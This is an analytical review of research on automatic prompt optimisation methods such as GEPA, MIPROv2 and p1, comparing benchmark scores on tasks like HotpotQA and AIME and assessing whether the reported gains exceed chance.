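Agrawal and colleagues gave GEPA about as many rollouts as MIPROv2 used on each task. On Qwen3 8B, they also tried GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights instead of its prompt. GRPO samples several answers to each question and makes the better ones more likely.

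The six tasks include HotpotQA and two sets of mathematics problems. IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions about its output. In HoVer, the model must find the Wikipedia articles needed to check a claim. In PUPA, a trusted model must ask an outside model for help without revealing the user's private details. The table gives test scores as percentages.

| Task (test questions) | Qwen3 8B, unoptimised | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GPT-4.1 Mini, unoptimised | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
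|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (300) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 | 38.0 | 58.0 | 69.0 |
| IFBench (294) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 47.8 | 49.2 | 52.7 |
| HoVer (300) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 46.3 | 48.3 | 51.7 |
| PUPA (221) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 78.6 | 83.4 | 94.5 |
| AIME 2025 (30, five attempts each) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 49.3 | 51.3 | 59.3 |
| LiveBench-Math (about 123) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 | 58.2 | 61.8 | 64.1 |
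| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 | 53.0 | 58.7 | 65.2 |

GEPA beat MIPROv2 on every task with both models. The 12-point lead on AIME 2025 highlighted in the paper's abstract comes from Qwen3 8B. GEPA raised the unoptimised program's score there by 4.7 points, or seven more correct answers in 150 attempts. The rest of the lead arose because MIPROv2 lowered the score by 7.3 points.

On GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA gained 10 points on AIME, or 15 more correct answers out of 150 attempts. If the attempts were independent, a gap of about 11 points would be statistically significant. Using the same problems for both prompts lowers that threshold, but attempting each problem five times raises it, because repeated attempts are less informative than attempts at different problems. The gain may well be real, but this test is too small to show it. The gains on LiveBench-Math, about four questions on one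 model and seven on the other, could also be chance.

The gains on HotpotQA, 20 and 31 points, are far too large to be due to chance. HotpotQA accounts for about two-fifths of GEPA's total gain on GPT-4.1 Mini.

GEPA also scored 6 points higher than GRPO on average, though GRPO did better on AIME. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts per task, while GEPA's budget averaged 3,936, about a sixth as many. The paper's claim of up to 35 times fewer rollouts comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. The search continued to 3,593 because GEPA had no way to detect that it had already found its best prompt.

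Wan and colleagues had found that choosing exemplars usually helped more than rewriting instructions, but in these experiments GEPA's instructions beat MIPROv2's combinations of instructions and exemplars. Exemplars still mattered on some tasks. Without them, MIPROv2 scored 38.0% on HotpotQA with GPT-4.1 Mini, no better than the unoptimised program. On PUPA, however, it scored 91.9% without exemplars, 8 points higher than with them.

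The prompts that GEPA generated for Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts generated for GPT-4.1 Mini itself. Most of the benefit was again outside mathematics. With the transferred prompts, scores rose by 27.7 points on HotpotQA, 3.3 on AIME and 1.1 on LiveBench-Math.

### Whether the baseline already asks for reasoning

Both mathematics programs consist of a single DSPy ChainOfThought step, which makes the model write its reasoning before the answer. DSPy's *Tutorial* on GEPA and AIME starts from the same kind of program. GEPA's gains on mathematics are therefore measured against a chain-of-thought baseline, although neither experiment tests the wording "Let's think step by step".

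An example for the separate GEPA software library starts from a plainer prompt, which tells the model to answer the question and put the result after "###" but doesn't ask for reasoning. According to the GEPA project's website, optimisation raised GPT-4.1 Mini's score on AIME 2025 from 46.6% to 56.6%, with GPT-5 rewriting the prompt.

The gain is again 10 points, and the starting score is only 2.7 points below the ChainOfThought program's. GPT-4.1 Mini probably writes out its steps on such problems without being asked, so asking for them changes little.

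On HotpotQA, the seed prompt leaves out much more. The program searches Wikipedia once, summarises the results and then writes a second search query. The seed prompt for writing that query is the field-by-field one quoted earlier, which does not mention the first search. A person who knew the program could have explained this in a sentence or two, but the comparison includes no such prompt. The large gain therefore does not show that GEPA writes better instructions than people do.

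### What GEPA adds to a prompt

For GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA expanded the HotpotQA seed prompt to more than a page. The new prompt explains that the query should find documents the first search missed. One of its rules is "Avoid merely paraphrasing the original question or restating known facts from `summary_1`." In one of its examples, the summary has the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, so the model should search for the region. The prompt also specifies the form of the query.

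Much of the benefit can come from one rewrite. On PUPA, the first revision on the path to the best prompt instructed the model to replace names, dates, places and links with general descriptions. This revision raised the score during the search from 82.3 to 91.0, and two more brought it to 94.7.

GEPA's prompts are long, but they are up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's, which consist mostly of exemplars. Shorter prompts cost less to run.

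GEPA prompts the rewriting model for "niche and domain specific factual information". Such facts help when they apply to many questions, as the privacy rules do in PUPA. In competition mathematics, a fact that solves one problem may be useless for the next.

Agrawal and colleagues also used GEPA to search for prompt additions that lower accuracy. The resulting prompt mixed trivia about honey, the Nile and dolphins into the instructions. GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME 2025 fell from 76% to 10%, mainly because it ended most replies with the literal placeholder "final answer" instead of a number. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the prompt made the model worse at mathematics.

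### Why mathematics gives a weak signal

In *p1*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated why prompt optimisation works on some tasks and fails on others. They used reinforcement learning to train a model that writes prompts, keeping the model that answers the questions fixed. At each step, the prompt writer produced 16 prompts, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. This steadily improved the score on IFBench but had no effect on AIME.

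Suppose there are N prompts and K questions, and the model answers each question M times under each prompt. Let q with indices n and k be the true chance that prompt n leads to a correct answer to question k. Luck in the sampled answers gives prompt n's measured score a variance of

$$L_n=\frac{\sum_k q_{nk}\,(1-q_{nk})}{K^2M}$$

Let L̄ be the average of this luck over all the prompts, and let D be the variance of the prompts' true accuracies, which measures the real differences between them. The expected variance of the measured scores is then

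$$\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)\bar L + D$$

With only one answer to each of 30 problems, a prompt's score has a standard error of up to 9 points, which can easily hide a real difference between prompts. Sampling more answers per problem reduces part of this error.

Adding questions also reduces the effect of luck, but it can shrink the real differences between prompts. Suppose prompt A solves one problem 80% of the time and another 40% of the time, while prompt B does the reverse. The prompts differ by 40 points on each problem, but both average 60%, so the average gives an optimiser no basis for choosing between them.

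Gao and colleagues measured the real differences between prompts and the differences due to chance, using 128 answers to each problem under each prompt. On AIME, the real differences shrank faster than the chance differences as they added problems, so a larger set gave a weaker signal even with the same number of answers per problem. On IFBench, the two shrank at about the same rate.

They attribute this to IFBench's questions being more alike, so that a good prompt helps with many of them. But by the formula, unrelated preferences would also produce a constant ratio. A simpler partial explanation is that IFBench scores depended much more on the prompt to begin with.

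### Training on two problems

The paper's method, p1, selects questions before training. It scores 16 prompts on every question, estimates the real differences between the prompts for every pair of questions, and trains on a pair where those differences are large. The table gives results for Qwen3 4B, trained on problems from AIME 2024. HMMT is another mathematics competition.

| Method | AIME 2025 (%) | AIME 2026 (%) | HMMT, November 2025 (%) | HMMT, February 2026 (%) |
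|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unoptimised | 47.0 | 54.4 | 40.7 | 27.9 |
| GEPA, 15 training and 15 validation problems | 46.9 | 54.2 | 40.6 | 27.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, all 30 problems | 47.2 | 54.6 | 40.3 | 27.0 |
| p1, four problems | 48.2 | 55.7 | 42.1 | 28.1 |
| p1, first pair | 54.0 | 62.2 | 45.4 | 29.4 |
| p1, second pair | 50.1 | 57.2 | 42.3 | 28.3 |
| p1, one problem | 47.8 | 55.2 | 41.3 | 28.0 |
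| p1, a different single problem | 45.0 | 51.3 | 38.6 | 26.1 |

The model answered each test problem 64 times, so random variation in its answers could explain a gap of at most about 3 points on AIME. The first pair's gains of 7 and 8 points are well above that. They also appear on problems from two different years, which makes it less likely that the prompt happened to suit one small test.

But the results depend heavily on which problems are chosen. The second pair of problems raised the AIME score by less than half as much, and one of the single problems made the model worse. On Qwen3 1.7B with thinking mode on, the best p1 prompt raised the AIME 2025 score from 35.6% to only 37.0%. On IFBench with Qwen3 4B, training on all 64 questions raised the score from 35.0% to 39.5%, while training on four selected questions raised it to only 35.7%.

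Even with selected questions, GEPA still scored slightly below the unoptimised model when Gao and colleagues used the first pair as its training or validation set. They gave GEPA far fewer problems than Agrawal and colleagues, who used 45 for training and 45 for validation, so the two GEPA results do not directly contradict each other.

Selection also takes many rollouts. If it used 128 answers per question, as in the earlier measurements, it took 16 × 30 × 128, or about 61,000 rollouts, before training began. Agrawal and colleagues' GEPA search on AIME used 1,839 in total.

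The winning p1 prompt tells the model to write down its "raw, unfiltered" thoughts, including doubts, dead ends and other approaches. The second pair's prompt bans formal logic and demands wrong guesses, yet it beat the unoptimised model. Both prompts develop an idea from people, who told the prompt writer that the model should "think and reason like a human". Gao and colleagues' comparison does not include "Let's think step by step", so we don't know how much the longer instructions improve on it.

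GEPA's prompt contained advice on particular kinds of problem and a full solution to an AIME 2024 problem. It ended with "Final answer must be 23", the answer to that problem. The model's accuracy hardly changed, so it evidently ignored this line on most other problems.

### How many examples to use for each revision

Nie, Daull and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs*, examined a related choice, the number of examples the optimiser model receives before each revision. GEPA normally uses three. The researchers tried one, three and five on eight BIG-Bench Extra Hard tasks, using a different optimiser, OptoPrime, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

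Each task had 15 questions for training, 10 for validation and the rest, usually at least 175, for testing. Every search made 15 revisions. The table gives average accuracy over three searches, with the standard error.

| Task | One example (%) | Three examples (%) | Five examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck Languages | 18.3 ± 4.9 | 6.3 ± 1.0 | 19.0 ± 3.1 |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3 ± 3.9 | 38.9 ± 4.0 | 20.0 ± 9.9 |
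| Linguini | 14.9 ± 2.4 | 23.4 ± 1.2 | 17.0 ± 3.0 |
| Causal Understanding | 37.5 ± 14.6 | 40.8 ± 9.7 | 53.1 ± 1.8 |
| Disambiguation QA | 53.7 ± 3.6 | 29.5 ± 9.1 | 52.6 ± 3.5 |
| Boolean Expressions | 17.7 ± 0.5 | 23.8 ± 0.6 | 15.4 ± 3.4 |
| Movie Recommendation | 88.9 ± 3.8 | 68.3 ± 11.9 | 81.0 ± 1.6 |
| Boardgame QA | 34.1 ± 3.2 | 27.8 ± 0.9 | 27.6 ± 0.7 |

No batch size was best on every task. Batches of one example did best on three tasks, batches of three on three, and batches of five on two, though some of these leads are much smaller than the standard errors. Larger batches often raised validation accuracy sooner but then stopped helping. They also used more rollouts, because the number of revisions was the same for every batch size.

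The best number of examples can also depend on the software. On Causal Understanding, OptoPrime did best with five examples, while a DSPy optimiser scored 47.2% with one and 27.8% with five.

The searches could also edit the code that extracts the answer from each reply. This code initially looked for the text after "Answer:". Some of the differences between batch sizes may therefore come from better extraction rather than better reasoning.

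## Optimised prompts tested against the unoptimised prompt

A prompt search can return a prompt that is worse than the one it was meant to replace. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, ran 72 searches on Claude Haiku 4.5, and 49% of the resulting prompts scored below the zero-shot prompt. Each search had only 20 training questions. Other experiments produced large gains, including on the same model, but mostly where the unoptimised prompt left out something useful or discouraged the model from reasoning.

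### Seventy-two searches on Claude Haiku 4.5

Zhang and colleagues tested APE, OPRO, EvoPrompt, Promptbreeder, a method in the style of DSPy, and an optimiser of their own called PROSE. They ran each one three times on each of four datasets:

- Feedback-Bench, a set of answers to grade against a written rubric
- HelpSteer2, a collection of replies with ratings for qualities such as helpfulness
- WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users
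- XSum, a set of news articles to summarise in one sentence

Zhang and colleagues tested the final prompts on 100 questions from each of four datasets. None of the datasets is a mathematics or logic benchmark, so the results provide little evidence about the value of "Let's think step by step". The paper doesn't give the wording of the zero-shot prompt, so it is unclear whether that prompt asked for reasoning.

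If the searches had no effect, about half of the optimised prompts would score below the baseline by chance. The actual number was 35 of 72, which is why the paper's title refers to a coin. But the 72 results are not independent, because the 18 runs on each dataset share the same test questions and the same zero-shot prompt. If that prompt happens to do well on those questions, many of the 18 optimised prompts will score below it.

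The results also differ by dataset, which the overall rate does not show. Optimisation seems to have helped on HelpSteer2 but made no difference or done slight harm on the other three datasets. On HelpSteer2, all six methods beat the zero-shot prompt, by up to 6.8 points. If all 18 runs on that dataset beat it, then 35 of the 54 runs on the others, or 65%, must have scored below it.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement on HelpSteer2 to its rewarding "a format the model can produce but does not default to". Haiku normally replied in unstructured prose, but scored higher when the prompt led it to give structured JSON based on the rating rubric. This explanation is plausible and fits the gains from answer format in earlier experiments, but it rests on one successful dataset. Zhang and colleagues also suggest a ten-minute test for headroom before any search. The test would be more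 convincing if it correctly predicted gains on new tasks.

### The same methods on Amazon Nova Lite

Zhang and colleagues repeated the 72 searches on Nova Lite, a model from Amazon, and more of them failed.

| Method | Feedback-Bench | HelpSteer2 | WildBench | XSum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 80.4 | 70.7 | 64.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| APE | 81.1 | 69.4 | 64.4 | 73.9 | 72.2 |
| OPRO | 81.9 | 70.0 | 64.2 | 73.5 | 72.4 |
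| EvoPrompt | 81.0 | 69.7 | 62.9 | 71.8 | 71.4 |
| Promptbreeder | 80.2 | 72.8 | 65.6 | 72.9 | 72.9 |
| DSPy-style | 81.0 | 69.1 | 60.2 | 73.3 | 70.9 |
| PROSE | 80.4 | 70.0 | 64.6 | 72.8 | 72.0 |

Of the 24 optimised scores, 14 are below the zero-shot score, 7 are above it and 3 are equal. The best average gain is 0.6 points, which is very small for tests of 100 questions.

All six optimisation methods helped Haiku on HelpSteer2, but five of them made Nova Lite perform worse. Whether optimisation helps therefore doesn't depend on the task alone. Zhang and colleagues advise developers to test again after every model update.

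PROSE was meant to find more dependable prompts. It ranks candidates mainly by average score, but 30% of the ranking depends on how consistent a prompt is and how badly it does on its worst questions. It was no more robust than the simpler methods.

### What two-step systems can tell us about single prompts

The paper also reports 18,000 evaluations of systems in which one model call passes its output to another. They address the separate question of whether a developer has to optimise the two prompts together.

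Zhang and colleagues crossed ten prompts for the first step with ten for the second and scored the combinations. For first prompt i and second prompt j, the interaction is

$$\bar Y_{ij}-\bar Y_i-\bar Y_j+\bar Y$$

The first term is the pair's average score, the next two are the averages for each prompt across all its partners, and the last is the overall average. Suppose the overall average is 70, one prompt averages 72 and the other 73. Without interaction, the pair should score 75. A score of 80 would mean the two prompts work especially well together.

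The interactions between prompts were never significant (p > 0.52), so choosing each prompt separately would have worked about as well in these systems. That saves effort in a two-step system, but it doesn't show whether either prompt is worth optimising, because a prompt that supplies a missing fact could improve every combination equally and produce no interaction. The evidence on single prompts comes from the optimisation runs.

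### Six datasets with GPT-4o-mini

In *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht compared an error-driven optimiser with zero-shot prompts and exemplars. They tested every prompt on the same 200 questions per dataset. The fixed-exemplar prompts contained 100, 200 or 300 solved questions, and the retrieval method chose the five most similar questions from a pool of the same size. The table gives the range over the three sizes.

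| Dataset | Zero-shot (%) | Fixed exemplars (%) | Retrieved exemplars (%) | Optimiser (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary Math QA | 54.5 | 58.5–62.5 | 60.5–66.0 | 51.5–56.0 |
| Logical Fallacy Detection | 78.0 | 80.0–85.0 | 79.0–85.5 | 75.0–77.5 |
| Navigate | 66.5 | 69.5–71.5 | 64.0–68.0 | 66.0–69.0 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions on a passage) | 90.0 | 88.0–88.5 | 87.5–89.5 | 87.5–89.5 |
| Social IQA (everyday social situations) | 77.5 | 77.0–78.0 | 74.5–78.5 | 78.0–79.0 |
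| Fact Checker | 80.5 | 81.5–86.5 | 84.5–86.5 | 79.5–81.5 |
| Average | 74.5 | 76.9–77.8 | 75.8–78.3 | 74.0–74.3 |

The optimiser's average was slightly below zero-shot at every size, by less than chance could explain. More training questions did not help it.

The researchers found no significant difference between the best and second-best configurations on any of the five datasets they tested. They skipped Fact Checker because three configurations tied for first place. The tests compared only the top two configurations on each dataset, so they don't show that all the methods are equally good. The zero-shot prompt was in the top two only on BoolQ, where it came first.

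Exemplars seem to have helped, judging by the table. The best average was 3.3 points above zero-shot with fixed exemplars and 3.8 points above with retrieved ones. On 1,200 questions, a gap of about 2.5 points would be significant if two prompts gave different results on 20% of them. Each average is the best of three, so the true gains are probably a little smaller.

None of these prompts included a reasoning trigger. The base prompts asked for an answer without explanation, such as only the correct option on Elementary Math QA, or only "True" or "False" on Navigate. The optimiser model was also told to preserve the output format when it revised a prompt, so the search was unlikely to reveal that written steps help. The researchers leave chain-of-thought prompting to future work.

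GPT-4o-mini also revised its own prompts, for at most three rounds. This setup fairly tests a short, inexpensive search within a fixed answer format. A search allowed to add reasoning instructions might have done much better on the arithmetic questions.

### Hand-written prompts when training data is scarce

*MAGE* (Singh, July 2026) included "Let's think step by step". The study used GPT-4o-mini on a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, with 30 for training and 50 for testing. Singh calls this set GSM8K-Hard, but it is not the version of GSM8K with larger numbers that Sprague and colleagues used.

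MAGE extends GEPA with a memory of earlier searches, a selection rule that also accounts for prompt length and safety, and an evaluator that changes during the search. The table gives averages and standard deviations over five runs.

| Prompt or method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain instruction, the seed prompt | 62.4 ± 2.7 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 68.0 ± 2.5 |
| Hand-written mathematics prompt | 70.0 ± 2.5 |
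| OPRO, which returned the seed | 62.4 ± 2.7 |
| GEPA, Singh's own implementation | 34.0 ± 7.0 |
| MAGE | 46.4 ± 7.3 |

Both hand-written reasoning prompts beat every reflective optimiser (one that revises prompts by examining failures). Singh concludes that strong fixed prompts can be the better choice when there are only about 30 training examples.

With 50 test problems, a score of 68% has a standard error of about 6.6 points. The standard deviations in the table are smaller because all five runs used the same problems. The two hand-written reasoning prompts differ by one problem, and the trigger leads the seed by about three, so neither gap is good evidence that one prompt is better. GEPA's loss of 28 points is too large to be due to chance.

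Singh attributes that loss to overfitting, in which a prompt suits the training problems but fails on others. The training scores don't fit this explanation, because an overfitted prompt should do well on the training problems. In the one run for which Singh lists those scores, GEPA's score rose only from 33.3% to 40.0%.

The seed's accuracy is also inconsistent, at 62.4% in the main table but about 33% in another passage. If Singh scored the optimised prompts by whatever method gave 33%, GEPA's 34.0% would mean almost no change. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that GEPA does harm, though it is a good reminder to test the trigger before starting a search.

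Singh started MIPROv2 from a DSPy program that already asked for reasoning, so it is a partial exception to the pattern of weak starting prompts. Its score fell from 71.1% to 68.9%, well within the variation between runs. On a set of logic problems from BIG-Bench Hard, GEPA and the unchanged seed prompt both scored 79.2%, and MAGE scored 80.0%.

In one run with Llama 3.1 8B, GEPA and MAGE returned the same prompt, which began "Solve the math problem step by step". A person could have written roughly the same prompt without a search.

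### How large a gain chance produced

An experimenter can check whether the best of many optimised prompts is really better by estimating how much it would appear to gain by luck. Marchenko and Somov did this for three classification datasets in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, using Gemma 3 12B as the scorer model. They compared a seed prompt with prompts from several optimisers, including APE, ProTeGi, EvoPrompt and GEPA, and with eleven one-line edits of the seed.

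Their calculation has three steps:

1. They draw a new test set at random from the existing questions, allowing repeats, and measure each prompt's gain over the seed on it.
2. They subtract each prompt's original gain, so that only random variation is left, and record the largest remaining value.
3. They repeat this 4,000 times and average the recorded values.

The average is the gain that the best prompt would show if none were truly better than the seed prompt. Each draw uses the same questions for every prompt because similar prompts tend to make similar errors.

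The main measure was accuracy on the group where the model did worst, such as comments about one identity or text in one language. The table compares it with accuracy over the whole test. Both measures give equal weight to the two answer classes.

| Dataset | Prompts compared | Worst group: best gain / expected by chance (points) | Whole test: best gain / expected by chance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
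| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 36 | 1.9 / 2.7 | 0.7 / 0.8 |
| MultiNLI (contradictions between sentences) | 33 | 3.8 / 1.4 | 2.3 / 0.4 |
| Toxic text in six languages | 20 | 3.4 / 1.9 | 1.1 / 0.6 |

On CivilComments, the best of 36 prompts gained less than chance alone would give on average. The gain on MultiNLI was significant by this test. The gain on toxic text in six languages was above the chance average but not significant, because chance can easily produce a gain larger than its average.

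Luck adds about three times as much to the worst-group score as to the whole-test score, because each group contains only part of the test and the worst group can change between prompts. A gain of 2.7 points therefore cannot be used as a general allowance for luck with 36 prompts.

These figures don't apply directly to reasoning prompts either, because every task had two possible answers and the model could write at most 16 tokens. Two prompts that lead to different written reasoning may produce different answers to more questions, which would increase the gain expected by chance.

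Four optimised prompts significantly improved results for the group that had scored lowest under the unoptimised seed prompt. The researchers then tested these four prompts on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B. None of the gains held on either model, and three of the eight results were significant losses. Even a statistically significant gain may depend on the model used in the search.

### A larger training set on Claude Haiku 4.5

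Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, got much better results from Claude Haiku 4.5 than Zhang and colleagues did. They used 100 training and 150 validation questions, with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the optimiser model. They tested GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad, which revises a prompt using written criticism of its results.

Their seed prompt for HotpotQA asked for only a JSON object. The table shows how often the answer in that object exactly matched the reference, averaged over three searches. Replies were limited to 200 tokens during the search and in the first test. Han and Kim later tested the same prompts with a limit of 1,024 tokens.

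| Prompt | 200 tokens (%) | 1,024 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unoptimised | 19.3 | 19.3 |
| GEPA | 53.6 | 62.2 |
| MIPROv2 | 40.6 | 63.9 |
| TextGrad | 51.7 | 54.9 |

Gains of 21 to 45 points are far too large to be due to chance. The optimised prompts often led the model to reason before the JSON object, even though nearly all of them still contained the instruction to output only JSON. At the lower limit on reply length, 14% to 47% of replies ended before giving an answer. At the higher limit, this no longer happened and accuracy rose further.

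The unoptimised prompt discouraged the model from writing its reasoning, and the searches found prompts that led it to do so anyway. Han and Kim did not test the effect of reasoning separately or include a hand-written prompt that asked for it, so their results don't show whether the optimised prompts would have beaten "Let's think step by step".

Reasoning is unlikely to explain the whole gain. On SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about short passages, accuracy rose from 35% to between 72% and 78%. The answers are usually phrases from the passage. Part of the gain may come from the model giving only that phrase, because a correct answer with extra words counts as wrong under exact-match scoring.

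On IFEval, which tests instruction following, the unoptimised prompt already scored 90.8%, and the optimised prompts did no better on average. *Optimization before Evaluation* similarly found, in five models from 2024, that optimising prompts for each model raised the best score on all eight datasets but helped little where models were already strong. It ran one search per case, so some of the smaller gains could be due to chance.

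### Six tasks with a simpler search

In *Simplicity Goes Far*, Chen (2026) checked GEPA's published gains by re-running it on the six tasks from its original paper and adding a simpler search as a control. Like APE, the control has a model propose prompts from solved examples, without seeing failed attempts, and keeps the prompt with the best validation score. The table gives test scores for GPT-4.1 Mini.

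| Task | Unoptimised (%) | Simple search (%) | GEPA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 36.1 | 59.0 | 65.0 |
| IFBench | 48.1 | 51.5 | 49.8 |
| HoVer | 40.3 | 54.7 | 49.7 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 94.1 | 90.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 40.0 | 48.0 | 48.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | 55.8 | 59.5 | 64.2 |
| Average | 50.2 | 61.1 | 61.1 |

GEPA's average gain of 11 points is close to the 12 points Agrawal and colleagues reported. The simple search gained as much with fewer than half the rollouts on average. It did especially well on PUPA, where a short rule about removing private details was enough. GEPA still scored higher on HotpotQA and LiveBench-Math, although these results come from single runs.

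Validation scores on IFBench were very misleading. The simple search's prompt scored 96.7% on the validation questions and 51.5% on the test. Chen describes this as a winner's curse, but luck cannot explain the whole 45-point gap. If the search compared 20 equally good prompts on 30 questions, picking the best would add about 17 points at most. The validation questions were probably easier as well.

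### Stronger optimiser models and more questions

Krazius and colleagues tested an imitation of PE2, the optimiser from *Prompt Engineering a Prompt Engineer* (Ye, Axmed and colleagues, 2023). In the original experiment, GPT-4 revised prompts for text-davinci-003, starting from "Let's think step by step". PE2 raised the score from 86.0% to 92.3% on MultiArith and from 60.9% to 64.0% on GSM8K. The optimised MultiArith prompt kept the instruction to calculate step by step and added reminders to consider every detail and to add or subtract as needed.

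These gains are over a reasoning trigger, so they are better evidence for optimisation than gains over a prompt that forbids explanation. However, they come from an older model. The stronger optimiser model may also have helped, but the two studies differ in too many ways to isolate its effect.

*ESPO* (2026) tests that effect more directly by replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the weaker Qwen2.5 32B as the optimiser model while keeping the same scorer model. This lowered accuracy for every method that needed an optimiser model. On a dataset of tweets, the weaker optimiser model still raised accuracy from 37.6% to between 61.4% and 68.8%. Evidently, a weak optimiser model can greatly improve a prompt whose initial accuracy is far below what the scorer model can achieve.

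*Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (2026) found that its method worked better with stronger optimiser models. On LiveBench-Math, its largest gain over the initial prompt was 12.4 points.

More labelled questions help the program identify better revisions, but they don't guarantee that any exist. Hu and Tang found that held-out gains grew with the number of selection questions on TREC, a task of sorting questions into types, but not on GSM8K. On TREC, at least 75% of the first revisions of a one-sentence prompt improved on it. Across their test settings, only 4% to 39% of later revisions improved on the prompt they were meant to replace.

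## Prompt search on reasoning models, and which edits help

Reasoning models write out their steps without being asked, so an optimiser gains little by rediscovering "Let's think step by step". Yang and Li (2026), in *Compile as Hypothesis*, tested four kinds of optimiser on such models and found almost no improvement over the unoptimised prompt. The exception was GEPA on gpt-6, which gained at least 14 points on one task. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, compared individual revisions to see which kinds of edit were associated with better scores.

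### Three business tasks

Yang and Li built two of the four optimisers. Both treat a prompt as a set of parts, such as a role, constraints, exemplars and an output format, and search for better settings of each part. One changes the parts at random, and the other favours changes suggested by a profile of the model's strengths and weaknesses.

The other two were GEPA and ESPO. GEPA rewrites the whole prompt after reading failed attempts. ESPO sorts all the wrong answers into a few patterns, rewrites the prompt in four ways and keeps the version that wins most often on 20 resampled validation sets.

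The main scorer model was Alibaba's qwen3.8-flash, with reasoning switched on. Each search used 5 questions for development and 8 for validation, and the test used 20. The table gives average scores out of 100 for Yang and Li's own search when it started from the zero-shot prompt and when it started from a version they had edited using rules based on the model's profile.

| Task | Zero-shot | Hand-written | Search from the zero-shot prompt | Search from the altered prompt |
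|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 66.7 | 66.9 | 66.6 | 30.9 |
| Contract extraction | 97.7 | 97.8 | 97.7 | 70.4 |
| Mathematics | 84.4 | 84.4 | 84.4 | 77.7 |

The first three columns are almost identical. GEPA gained only 0.2 points on financial analysis, and Yang and Li found no measurable gain from ESPO. In its own paper, ESPO raised average accuracy on seven datasets from 31% to 75%, but the starting prompts were deliberately weak, and one of them told the model to refuse to answer.

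The averages in the last column are low mostly because some runs collapsed. Three of five runs on financial analysis scored 13 or 14, and one of three on contract extraction scored 17. The altered prompts started 20 to 53 points behind, and the short search often did not repair them.

Both searches used structured prompts and differed in their starting point, so the results mainly support starting from a prompt that already works. Yang and Li instead credit their structured prompts with preventing collapse.

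The collapsed runs probably failed on format more than on reasoning. The scores combine accuracy and format, and the figures in the paper suggest each counts for about half on financial analysis. A well-formatted reply with every answer wrong would then score about 50, so a score of 13 means most replies also lost marks for format.

The ties are weaker evidence than they look because the test had only 20 questions. Even if two prompts gave the same result on all 20, they could still differ on up to about 14% of similar questions (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Yang and Li treat differences below 1 point as noise because repeated runs of one prompt on the same day varied by 0.7 points. That threshold accounts for variation in the model's answers, but not for the chance selection of test questions.

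### Three kinds of headroom

Yang and Li explain their results by dividing headroom according to why the model loses marks:

- It lacks a fact or a skill.
- It runs out of room to finish its answer.
- It uses the wrong format or misunderstands what the task requires.

They argue that a better prompt can repair only errors of format or protocol, the last kind.

To test the effect of missing knowledge, they used Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. They chose 90 questions on which the model was right about 10% of the time. All six prompting methods got 2 or 3 of the 30 test questions right. GEPA had added specialist advice, such as conventions for writing molecules as text, but the advice didn't help.

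A second round with 100 questions found no significant difference between GEPA's prompt and the zero-shot prompt (p = 0.219). An exact test gives that p-value when one prompt correctly answers five questions that the other misses, and the reverse happens on one question. The result is therefore compatible with a difference of about 4 points. The first round was too small to detect anything but a very large gain.

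The GPQA Diamond test was larger, with 190 questions. Five methods scored between 85.3 and 86.8, and GEPA rejected every revision it tried in 28 rounds. Running one unchanged prompt twice gave 87.3 and 88.6, a difference almost as large as the range across the five methods.

Two days later, the same prompt scored 65.0. Yang and Li attribute the drop to a temporary change by the company serving the model. The drop was far larger than any difference between prompts, so an experimenter comparing a new prompt with an old baseline score could easily have mistaken it for an effect of the wording.

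On AIME, qwen3.8-flash solved all 60 problems from 2024 and 2025, so the benchmark can no longer show a gain from prompt optimisation on a model like this. GPT-4.1 Mini had room to improve, since it solved only about half of the 2025 problems before GEPA optimised its prompt.

When a model lacks knowledge, Yang and Li recommend using a stronger model or giving it access to documents instead of running a prompt search. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) tested different models and prompts on a mathematics competition with 50 problems. gpt-oss-120b solved about 8 more problems than the smaller gpt-oss-20b, while changing the prompt raised or lowered the number solved by about 2.

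To test a limit on output length, Yang and Li cut replies off at 150 tokens. The score fell to 15, and none of the six methods raised it. But 150 tokens leave a reasoning model almost no room to reason. With a looser limit, a prompt can get the model to finish before the cutoff, as the short formats did for Phi-4 Mini.

### Larger tests on reasoning models

*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) tested GEPA on two reasoning models, using many more questions. The baseline was a one-line prompt, which for mathematics was an instruction to solve the problem and put the answer in a box. The HotpotQA scores measure how closely the words of an answer match those of the reference answer.

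| Model and test | One-line prompt | Hand-written | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, HotpotQA (500 questions) | 81.5 | 79.4 | 80.9 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, HotpotQA (500 questions) | 82.2 | 79.7 | 82.2 |
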